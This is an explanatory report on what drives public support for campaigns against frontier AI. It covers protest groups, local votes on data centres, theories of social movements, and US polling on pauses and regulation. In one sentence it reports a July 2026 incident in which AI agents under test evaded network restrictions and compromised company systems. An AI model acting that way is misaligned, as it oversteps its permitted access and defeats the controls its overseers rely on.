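# What drives public support for campaigns against frontier AI

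## Campaigns, kinds of support and three explanations

Campaigns against frontier AI are organised efforts to make companies or governments pause, ban or restrict work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They have multiplied since 2023. By the end of 2026 they included marches past the offices of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and votes in small American towns on whether to allow data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. Social scientists have studied campaigns for decades, mostly on other subjects such as civil rights and asylum, and much of what can be said about support for AI campaigns relies on that older work.

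Any explanation of public support has to account for its strength in opinion polls and local votes on data centres, and for the small turnout at marches. In US polls, majorities favour slowing AI down or regulating it more tightly. Yet a march for a pause in San Francisco in July 2026 drew only about 400 people, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), and one in London that November drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026). Also in November, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry won one of them, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

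### What the campaigners ask for

The sociologist Charles Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, defined a campaign as a sustained, organised public effort to make collective claims on authorities. It involves at least three parties: the people making the claim, the target of the claim, and a public of some kind. It outlasts any single event, so one petition or rally is not a campaign, though most campaigns include both.

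*Contentious Politics* (Tilly and Tarrow, 2015) uses "claim" for anything from a timid request to a direct attack, provided that it would affect someone else's interests if it succeeded. Politics is contentious when people make such claims together and a government is involved, even as a third party. The target can be a private company. Opponents of slavery in Britain and America targeted slaveholders before they turned to governments.

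Campaigners against frontier AI have used at least six methods:

- Street protest. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, calls for a pause in frontier AI development and holds marches in London. Stop the AI Race, which the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi leads, marches in San Francisco with a single demand: the head of every major AI company should publicly commit to a pause if every other major company credibly does the same.
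- Civil disobedience. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group also holds ordinary protests. Protagon's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on The Times of London, describes one with about 25 people in red "Stop AI" shirts.
- Open letters. In 2023 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too.
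- Lawsuits. Local groups have gone to court to stop data centres, as Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes.
- Bills. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.
- Local opposition. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a place of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. The commission's vice chair told them that about three people usually attend.

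The 2023 statement was a single declaration, so by Tilly's test it becomes part of a campaign only where people keep pressing its claim. Trazzi's effort meets the test more easily. Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, and the marches of 2026 made much the same conditional demand of other companies.

The demands differ as much as the methods do. Pull the Plug, a British group that has marched with PauseAI, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The demand in several Ohio towns was a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Someone could support such a ban without having a view on a worldwide pause.

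Campaigners also make claims about themselves. Tilly separated programme claims (what they want done) from identity claims (that they form a united force that matters) and standing claims (that they have ties to, or resemble, other recognised political actors). Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported Pull the Plug when it marched in London on 5 December 2026 (A News, *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). This support shows onlookers who the campaign's allies are, but gives them no information about AI. They may like the campaign's policy but dislike its allies.

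### Four things that pass for public support

"Public support" covers agreement with the demand, approval of the campaigners, the importance people give the issue, and action. Most polls on AI policy measure agreement. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, call anyone who believes in a movement's goals an adherent, whether or not that person helps. People who watch without sharing or opposing the goals are the bystander public.

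Approval of the campaigners is a judgement about people, and even someone who attends a march can agree with its cause without approving of them. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI threatens human existence, went to the London march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug held in February 2026. A headcount would have included him as a supporter, but he found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to lend weight to what he saw as general left-wing hostility to big technology companies.

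Political scientists use the term "salience" for how important an issue is to voters compared with other issues. A voter may favour strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate based on their policies on rent or hospitals.

Action covers signing petitions, donating, marching and voting. These require very different commitments, from a minute to sign a petition to a day spent marching. McCarthy and Zald call those who give a movement organisation resources, including time and money, its constituents. Voting is private, and voters need not join anything or know who the campaigners are. But someone must first put the question on the ballot, which has rarely happened for a worldwide pause. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents gathered 229 valid signatures, 17 more than required, to put a data centre limit on the ballot, and more than 76% of voters backed it, according to Alaska Native News'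 *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. A group named Brake wants the government to license every large AI training run, and a pollster surveys 1,000 adults. Of these, 700 favour licences. Only 250 think well of Brake, because most of the rest know it from a video of its members shouting at commuters. Thirty name AI among the country's most important issues. Six have signed Brake's petition, and nobody has given money or marched. One newspaper could accurately report 70% support and another 0.6%.

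A small turnout is poor evidence that people reject the demand, because even a large march includes only a small share of the public. In a country with 50 million adults, a march of 1,000 people is one adult in 50,000, and a poll of 1,000 would most likely miss every marcher. Even a march of 100,000 would be one adult in 500. It is fairer to compare marches with other marches, and by that measure the AI campaigns do look weak. Transformer put the February crowd in London at about 300 at its peak and called it tiny compared with the city's massive protests for other causes.

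### Resources, appearances and arguments

Resource mobilisation theory holds that a movement's success depends more on the money, labour, organisation and allies it can assemble than on the strength of people's grievances. McCarthy and Zald assumed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters, if the movement is well organised and an established elite lends it power and resources. They define a social movement as a set of opinions in a population, so a movement can be very large but barely organised. On this definition, it is normal for many more people to support a cause in polls than to march for it, and the campaigner's main task is to turn adherents, who share the movement's goals, into constituents, who contribute resources to it. Tilly objected to equating a movement with the people who favour its cause.

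The theory predicts that, among campaigns with equally popular demands, those with more money, staff, volunteers, existing networks and elite allies will gain more support, especially in the form of action. A worsening grievance should add little by itself. The data centre votes seem to contradict this, since technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from Data Center Resistance, a campaign group that takes a side in the dispute, and appears in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Resources also include labour and facilities, however, and the residents of Upper Sandusky had volunteers and outside lawyers who drafted their measure. But counting more things as resources makes it harder for any result to contradict the theory.

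Scholars of contentious politics offer a different explanation, that support depends on how campaigners look to others. Tilly held that movements display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Sober dress and the presence of clergy signal worthiness, matching banners signal unity, signatures and full streets signal numbers, and standing out in bad weather signals commitment. Wouters and Walgrave (2015), in *(De)mobilizing Description?*, proposed adding diversity, making the acronym dWUNC. An organiser against the Howell data centre described such diversity when he spoke of goths with nose rings and grandmothers with walkers on the same side.

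If appearances drive support, then of two campaigns with the same demand, the one whose people seem worthier, more united, more numerous, more committed and more varied should win more support. Approval of the campaigners should rise before agreement with their demand does. The predictions also depend on how the qualities combine. Wouters and Walgrave report that Tilly multiplied the first four to get a movement's impact. Under multiplication, a score near zero on any of them makes the impact small, so a hunger strike by two people should achieve very little despite their extreme commitment. When Wouters and Walgrave rated television coverage of protests, they added the scores instead, which lets a strong quality make up for a weak one. The explanation would be weakened if onlookers backed a demand to the same degree whatever the crowd behind it looked like.

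A technical argument is a case for restraint based on how AI systems work, what they can do or how they may fail. The idea that such arguments explain public support comes more from campaigners than from social-movement theory. People worried about AI safety long favored technical research and persuading insiders over public activism, as Understanding AI recounts, and many of them later made the same arguments at protests. In an interview in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a protester called Chris at the November march said that AI might soon pass human level, might not share human values, and might then wipe people out while pursuing power or whatever it took its task to be. Chris conceded that this sounds like science fiction.

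For such an argument to produce support, a listener has to hear it, understand it well enough to find it credible, come to see the risk as larger or nearer than before, and conclude that restraint would reduce the risk. If support does arise this way, it should be highest among people who have met the argument and believe it, and it should rise after events that bear the argument out. One such event may be an incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. Campaigns that explain the danger of AI best should also do better than those that hardly mention it. The data centre votes again fit poorly, because the reason press accounts most often give for local opposition is water use, which has nothing to do with how AI systems behave. Understanding AI describes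 the worry about water as greatly exaggerated.

### Telling the explanations apart

Neither resource mobilisation nor WUNC began as a theory of mass opinion. McCarthy and Zald set out to explain movement activity, such as how many organisations form, how they compete for funds and whom they recruit. They warn that winning over bystanders may be a poor use of scarce resources, since it may not bring in new resources. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) described WUNC as a widely cited but untested claim about what sways power-holders. They tested it on Belgian politicians, measuring the salience the politicians gave the issue, the position they took and what they intended to do.

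*The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) later applied dWUNC to ordinary citizens in Belgium and the United States, measuring their support for demonstrators in protests about asylum and police brutality. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* measured people's likelihood of joining a movement and noted that little research had examined how WUNC affects it. A display may increase support for demonstrators without changing people's view of the policy, and a result about asylum may or may not apply to AI.

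The explanations also overlap in practice. Tilly observed that displays of WUNC always depend partly on planning and coalition-building, and that modern movements put much of their work into making these displays look spontaneous. Organisers with money can hire staff and fill coaches, which increases the numbers at a protest. On 20 October 2026 protesters called for a moratorium on AI development in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. Protests in that many cities are a display of numbers and equally a sign that somebody was organised enough to arrange them.

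The 2023 statement on extinction is even harder to assign to one explanation. Its signatories are a resource because they are elite allies. They are also dignitaries, whose presence Tilly lists as a sign of worthiness, and their names make a technical argument more credible. If public concern rose after the statement, any of the three explanations could account for the rise. An experiment could distinguish between them by showing some people the argument alone, some the argument with the famous names, and some the names with hardly any argument.

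Comparing pause marches with data centre votes cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because the two differ in what they demand, how local the harm is, who takes part and what supporters have to do. Comparisons in which most of these factors are the same, such as two protests with the same demand but different participants, provide stronger evidence.

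## What the public already wants from AI policy

Most Americans want binding rules for advanced AI, and pollsters found similar views in 2023, when campaigns against frontier AI were just starting. Measured support for a pause or a ban ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending largely on which other policies the pollster offers as options.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The most direct comparison of rival policies is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. In June 2026 the institute, a non-profit, offered voters three approaches to the most advanced AI, two at a time:

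- Mandatory standards. Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails that stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control.
- A temporary ban. Nobody may build systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.
- No regulation. Users bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.

Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rest were unsure.

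Pollsters call this format a forced choice. It measures which of two options a person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it, whether they like either option, or what they would pick from a longer list. Together, the three results give a rough idea of what people would pick if offered all three options. Anyone whose favourite is the ban should choose it over both alternatives, so it can be the favourite of at most about 21% of voters. By the same reasoning, at most about 8% can favour having no regulation most. The ban scored 42 points higher against no regulation than against regulation, and most of that gap must be people who prefer a ban to no regulation but prefer regulation to a ban. These inferences assume that people answer consistently and that similar people saw each pair.

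The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. That is reasonable, but a campaigner for a ban could reply that where lawmakers are not offering mandatory standards, the choice is between a ban and no regulation, and the ban wins easily. The 66% for standards may also depend on voters' confidence that the standards would work. A voter who thinks nobody can yet build guardrails against AI evading human control has a good reason to prefer the ban.

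### How support for a pause varies

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a six-month pause in 2023. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, well above 21%. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each policy separately, so they could support both, and three kinds of regulation drew more support than the pause.

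Before respondents gave those ratings, the polling firm, Bryson Gillette, described "superhuman" AI to them and told them that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents also judged lists of benefits, such as curing diseases, and of risks, including human extinction. The material covered both sides, but it made respondents think about AI for longer than most people ever do.

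Two polls from September 2026 fall in between. In a poll for Politico, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults whether to pause AI development to reduce its risks or to continue. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. It found that 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

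| Poll | Demand | Alternative on offer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | None; each policy rated separately | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on stronger systems | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico and Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks | Continue development | 48% |
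| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, among four options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on stronger systems | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Support is lowest when the poll question also offers a milder form of restraint. That may not explain every gap in the table, because the demands, dates and samples also differ between pollsters. But it is the most likely cause of the gap between the AI Policy Institute's two results, which come from a single survey.

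When the same institute asked voters whether companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. This policy is similar to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over standards. But "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's", and the agree-or-disagree question offered no alternative policy. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

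Fewer people also choose to slow AI down when a poll offers a middle answer. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. When a 2023 Public First poll, which AI Impacts compared with several others, included the option to continue at around the same pace, 33% chose slowing down, 39% chose the same pace and 11% chose accelerating. Given only two options in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters still preferred careful development to rapid development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

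More recently, majorities have said AI is developing too fast even when offered a middle answer. The research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI is developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said too slowly. However, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a long compilation of polls, includes a May 2026 poll by Politico and Public First in which less than half, 44%, said "too quickly".

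People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support any particular remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does, and they also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs, yet they wanted it to slow down. These wishes conflict, so a survey question that mentions only one of them will make public opinion look clearer than it is.

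### Who paid for the polls

The two surveys that tested bans and pauses in most detail both came from organisations with a position on the question. The AI Policy Institute said at its founding that it would advocate caution and clear rules set by policymakers, and it designed the 2026 questionnaire itself. The most popular option, mandatory standards, is close to what the institute recommends. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for a pause, and its survey found majority support for one.

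Neither coincidence shows that the figures are wrong, but an honest sponsor can still shape a result by choosing which options to pair, what respondents read first and which number to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it and named downsides such as slower innovation. It also published the wording of every question.

A separate weakness is that the AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from opt-in web panels, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left such polls out of a comparison of American surveys because one had found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked randomly recruited people the same question, 3% agreed. YouGov did get similar answers when it repeated some of the institute's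 questions in 2023, but its panel is also opt-in.

Pollsters with less at stake also find majority support for regulation. Quinnipiac University, which says it pays for all its own polls, found in September 2026 that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, while 9% were opposed (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80% of voters in May put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% think government has done too little to regulate AI. The majority for regulation therefore does not depend on who conducts the poll. The evidence that people prefer regulation to a ban, by 66% to 21%, is much weaker because it comes from one opt-in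 survey, although it is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that 30% favour stopping development.

Roser compared five surveys, all with random samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. The size of the gap depended on the answers available. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, had no such option, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good.

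Answers about extinction depend just as much on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll a few weeks later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is unlikely.

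The public's views appear milder still when the questions are about science. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 with funding from the University of Wisconsin's research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute. About 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI, and only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits.

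### Party and age

Partisan differences are small on specific safeguards and larger on broader questions, such as the pace of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were within six points of each other on the main safety questions, including the one on a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems (88% and 83%). In Labow's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the pace was "too fast". Public First found that 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

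President Trump's position may explain part of this. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Republicans can support an off switch without disagreeing with him, but they can't support a pause without doing so. If this explanation is right, the gap on pauses could widen as more people hear about the demand for a pause.

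The polls conflict on how attitudes to AI vary with age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, against 84% of the oldest group. But the ABC poll found the young most hostile, with 65% of adults under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited, about the same share as among people over 65.

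Some of the conflict may come from the samples. The surveys that found older people more worried covered likely or registered voters, while ABC, Gallup and Pew covered all adults, including young people who do not vote. Opt-in panels may also be least reliable for the young, as the Holocaust question suggests. The questions also differ, and a young person can dislike AI intensely but doubt that a federal rule is urgent. The random samples of all adults deserve more weight here, and they do not support the idea that mainly older people worry about AI.

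### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Surveys that cover many countries mostly measure mood, so they offer little evidence on whether people elsewhere would support a pause. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

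GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviewed earlier polls and concluded that the public in both the United States and Britain, where several of the marches have taken place, may be more worried than optimistic about AI. The review found mixed evidence even in those two countries and warned against applying its findings to others, so a campaign for a worldwide pause cannot assume that the American majority exists everywhere.

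### Agreement without salience

Few Americans put AI near the top of their concerns, though they may agree about it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance in January 2026, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose, which tests how well political messages raise support for Democrats, argued that voters see AI as part of a wider cost-of-living problem.

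A more recent ranking is no better for campaigners. AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, September 2026). Half of those voters said that AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had worked to defeat. That organisation had good reason to want AI to rank high, which makes the low ranking more believable. AI had not necessarily slipped since January, because the list of 13 issues probably left out most of the minor ones that AI outranked on the list of 39.

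Interested groups can make AI seem more important to voters by asking about it alone. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, called AI "a vote-moving issue" based on a poll it had commissioned (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Respondents can call one issue urgent without weighing it against others, as they would have to in a ranking.

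Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not "very front of mind" for most people, and that up to about a fifth answer "not sure" to some questions. Question wording can also sway weakly held views more easily. Blue Rose asked one set of people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, and the result was nearly tied, 44% to 41%. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole and offered "not sure" as an option, pessimists led 39% to 18%.

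When an issue has low salience, many people can support a campaign's demand while few give the campaign their limited time or money. A voter who ranks AI 29th has 28 other causes to help first, and gives politicians little reason to act on AI. Even voters who care about AI find it hard to use their vote to influence AI policy. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

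Some people who share a campaign's concerns also see no point in acting. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times about a fear of losing work to self-driving trucks and mentioned the film *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A campaign would gain nothing by further convincing Theusch of the danger. It would have to offer an action that seemed likely to work. A local ballot measure offers one, and voters can support it without ranking the issue against others. This is one reason data centres are an easier target than AI itself.

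However, rankings describe the average voter, and campaigns do not need the average voter to march. When the average voter gives AI low priority, the few people who put it first are harder to find, so the lists, networks and staff that help a campaign reach them become more valuable.

### Opinion that came before the campaigns

Much of the present support is older than the campaigns, so they cannot take credit for it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and then hardly moved, ending at 52% again in 2026. PauseAI began in 2023, and the hunger strikes and larger marches came two or three years later. The jump coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the first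 open letters. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

Other poll series that begin in 2023 show the same early concern. That August, 62% of voters told the AI Policy Institute they were concerned about the growth of AI and 21% said they were excited, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. In June 2026 the figures were 56% and 18%. In the 2023 survey, 76% also thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. At that time, most Americans could not have heard of any group campaigning on the subject.

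Campaigning may have had an effect despite the flat lines, because concern might otherwise have faded as people got used to AI. It did fade for a while in one series, from Gallup, where the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac found a similar recent rise when it asked about people's day-to-day lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

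Campaigns and fear for jobs are both possible causes of that rise. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Dramatic news seems a less likely cause. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 53% in its September 2026 poll, even though the July incident at OpenAI and a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents happened in between. To isolate a campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare people who encountered it with similar people who did not.

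They would also need to look at policies whose support has room to grow. Since 86% already favour independent safety standards, even a very effective campaign for them could win over few more people. A campaign for a pause has far more people left to persuade, including the many who would accept one only if the alternative were no rules. Both kinds of campaign could still make people care more about AI, or get more of them to act.

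## Money, organisations and volunteers

Campaigns need organisers to get people to act on opinions they already hold, and organisers need money or free time. PauseAI says it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, with groups in more than 15 countries. Investors and executives on the other side have spent many times that on a single congressional race. According to resource mobilisation theory, such differences in resources are a main reason some campaigns grow and others do not.

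### From grievances to organisations

In the 1970s McCarthy and Zald asked who gathers the money, labour, facilities and legitimacy that a movement needs. Most American sociologists at the time explained movements by grievances, arguing that people became frustrated, came to share a belief about what was wrong, and then organised. McCarthy and Zald doubted this sequence because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they joined in protest.

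People do not supply these things automatically, even for a cause they favour. The economist Mancur Olson had pointed out that movements seek collective goods, which also benefit people who did nothing to obtain them. If campaigners win a pause and it makes AI safer, people who did not take part will be safer too, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. McCarthy and Zald therefore looked for what makes taking part easier or more rewarding, such as a paid career in the movement or benefits that only participants receive.

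A movement organisation is a formal body that adopts a movement's goals and tries to achieve them. McCarthy and Zald called the organisations that share a broad goal a "social movement industry", because these organisations compete for donors and volunteers much as firms compete for customers. A wider range of organisations can appeal to more people. For example, someone unwilling to block a doorway with Stop AI might write to a politician at the suggestion of ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). McCarthy and Zald also assumed that every organisation puts its own survival first, since it can achieve nothing else if it closes.

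Persuading bystanders to become adherents takes advertising, press coverage or credible speakers. Turning adherents into constituents takes someone to ask for their time or money and something specific for them to do. If enough people already agree, this step may need no persuasion.

McCarthy and Zald's example is Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Older people had needed help with medical bills all along, but that had not led them to organise. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them only once the Medicare bill was before Congress, after the American Medical Association had claimed that older people were not complaining about their care.

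Personal contacts matter a great deal in getting supporters to act. In 1964 the Freedom Summer campaign recruited volunteers for the dangerous work of registering Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Those who went stood out more for their ties to other participants and their experience of organising than for the strength of their convictions.

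Some contributors gain nothing personally if a movement succeeds, like the white Northern liberals who supported the civil rights movement in the South. McCarthy and Zald call them conscience constituents. The rich have the most money to spare and the fewest grievances of their own, so the theory predicts that new organisations will form where sympathetic outsiders have money, even if the people with the grievance have little. Organisations that depend on these donations tend to employ professionals and leave little of the work to supporters.

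Campaigns against frontier AI don't fit this description neatly. Donors who fear human extinction expect to benefit from preventing it, as would everyone else, so in one sense they are not outsiders to the cause. But in practice the biggest donors resemble conscience constituents, because they are wealthy people whose lives AI has not yet made worse, and they pay professionals to do much of the work.

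### What the theory leaves out

McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial. They treated grievances as a constant and relied mostly on left-wing American organisations. *Soc 924*, a sociology reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traces their hypotheses to the idea that only resources matter, and calls some of those hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful.

Grievances do sometimes change suddenly. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 set off large protests, probably not because anti-nuclear groups suddenly had more money. A plan to build a data centre next to a small town is a similar shock on a smaller scale. Residents of Howell Township filled a planning meeting in response to such a plan, not because of a grant.

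McCarthy and Zald's account also leaves out how people interpret their situation. The same fact can leave people indifferent or make them furious, depending on whether they see it as bad luck or as a wrong that somebody is doing to them. A protester who warns of a 10% chance of extinction is describing a hazard. If she adds that a few executives are taking that chance with everybody's lives, she is describing an injustice, which is more likely to bring people onto the street. McCarthy and Zald allowed that organisers can define grievances and even create them, but their assumption that discontent is plentiful doesn't explain why one attempt works and another fails.

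Later scholars again used discontent and political opportunity, as well as resources, to explain social movements, and disagreed about where the resources come from. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes two versions of resource mobilisation theory, one stressing money and leadership from outside elites and the other stressing what the grassroots can supply. In AI, the Future of Life Institute fits the first version because it depends on large donors, while the data centre campaigns in Ohio and Michigan fit the second because they depended on neighbours.

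McCarthy and Zald focus on activity more than approval, which limits what their theory can explain about public support. Their first two hypotheses are that when a society has more spare money, movements get more of it, and that more organisations then form to compete for it. They say that these hypotheses don't predict which causes will gain and don't account for how strongly people hold their views. A campaign could follow the theory and double its staff and membership without changing public opinion.

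### What the campaigners have

PauseAI began with one founder, Joep Meindertsma, and an online chat server. Volunteers started national groups and trained others to start local ones. It formed a small paid team to run the organisation only in late 2025 and 2026. Spread evenly over three years and 15 countries, $600,000 comes to about $13,000 per country per year, which would not pay one salary in most of them. In mid-2026 PauseAI warned that it would run out of money that October.

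The finances of PauseAI's national groups are just as precarious. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the group's costs at about £100,000 a year, and in one appeal for donations the group said it had about three months of money left. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. It spends nearly all of its money on people. In *AMA*, its founder, Holly Elmore, budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and about $24,000 for running costs.

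Even a little organisation makes it much easier for people who are already worried about AI to act, though it doesn't change anyone's opinion. One volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and got a meeting. The politician's staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls at the time showed widespread worry. New volunteers in Australia now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague will join their first meeting if they want one.

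Not everyone who joins PauseAI shares its main goal. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less concerned about extinction than about other issues with AI. This fits McCarthy and Zald's observation that some people give a movement money and labour without any commitment to its values. Such members help PauseAI grow, but they also make its membership figures a poor measure of support for a pause.

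ControlAI has made the most progress with paid staff. It employed 9 to 15 people in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the British parliament. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted 125 British lawmakers who signed its statement within 16 months, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The statement calls AI an extinction risk and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About half of the lawmakers who had not supported ControlAI before meeting it went on to sign.

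lgonza set this against eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, got 87 MPs in about a year. Greenpeace, with more than 300 staff, collected 223,737 climate pledges from voters in 2023 and 2024 but did comparatively little with parliament. The comparison is favourable to ControlAI, and it comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI and let it comment on the draft. Some of the campaigns also asked politicians for much less than others did, so speed alone is a rough measure.

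Emails from the public brought in only an estimated 5 to 10 of ControlAI's 125 signatures. The group has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, and its British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails. Most of the other signatures came after a few employees asked for meetings. ControlAI says that many of the lawmakers it met had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. It persuaded them one at a time, and the number of supporters in parliament rose without any change in public opinion.

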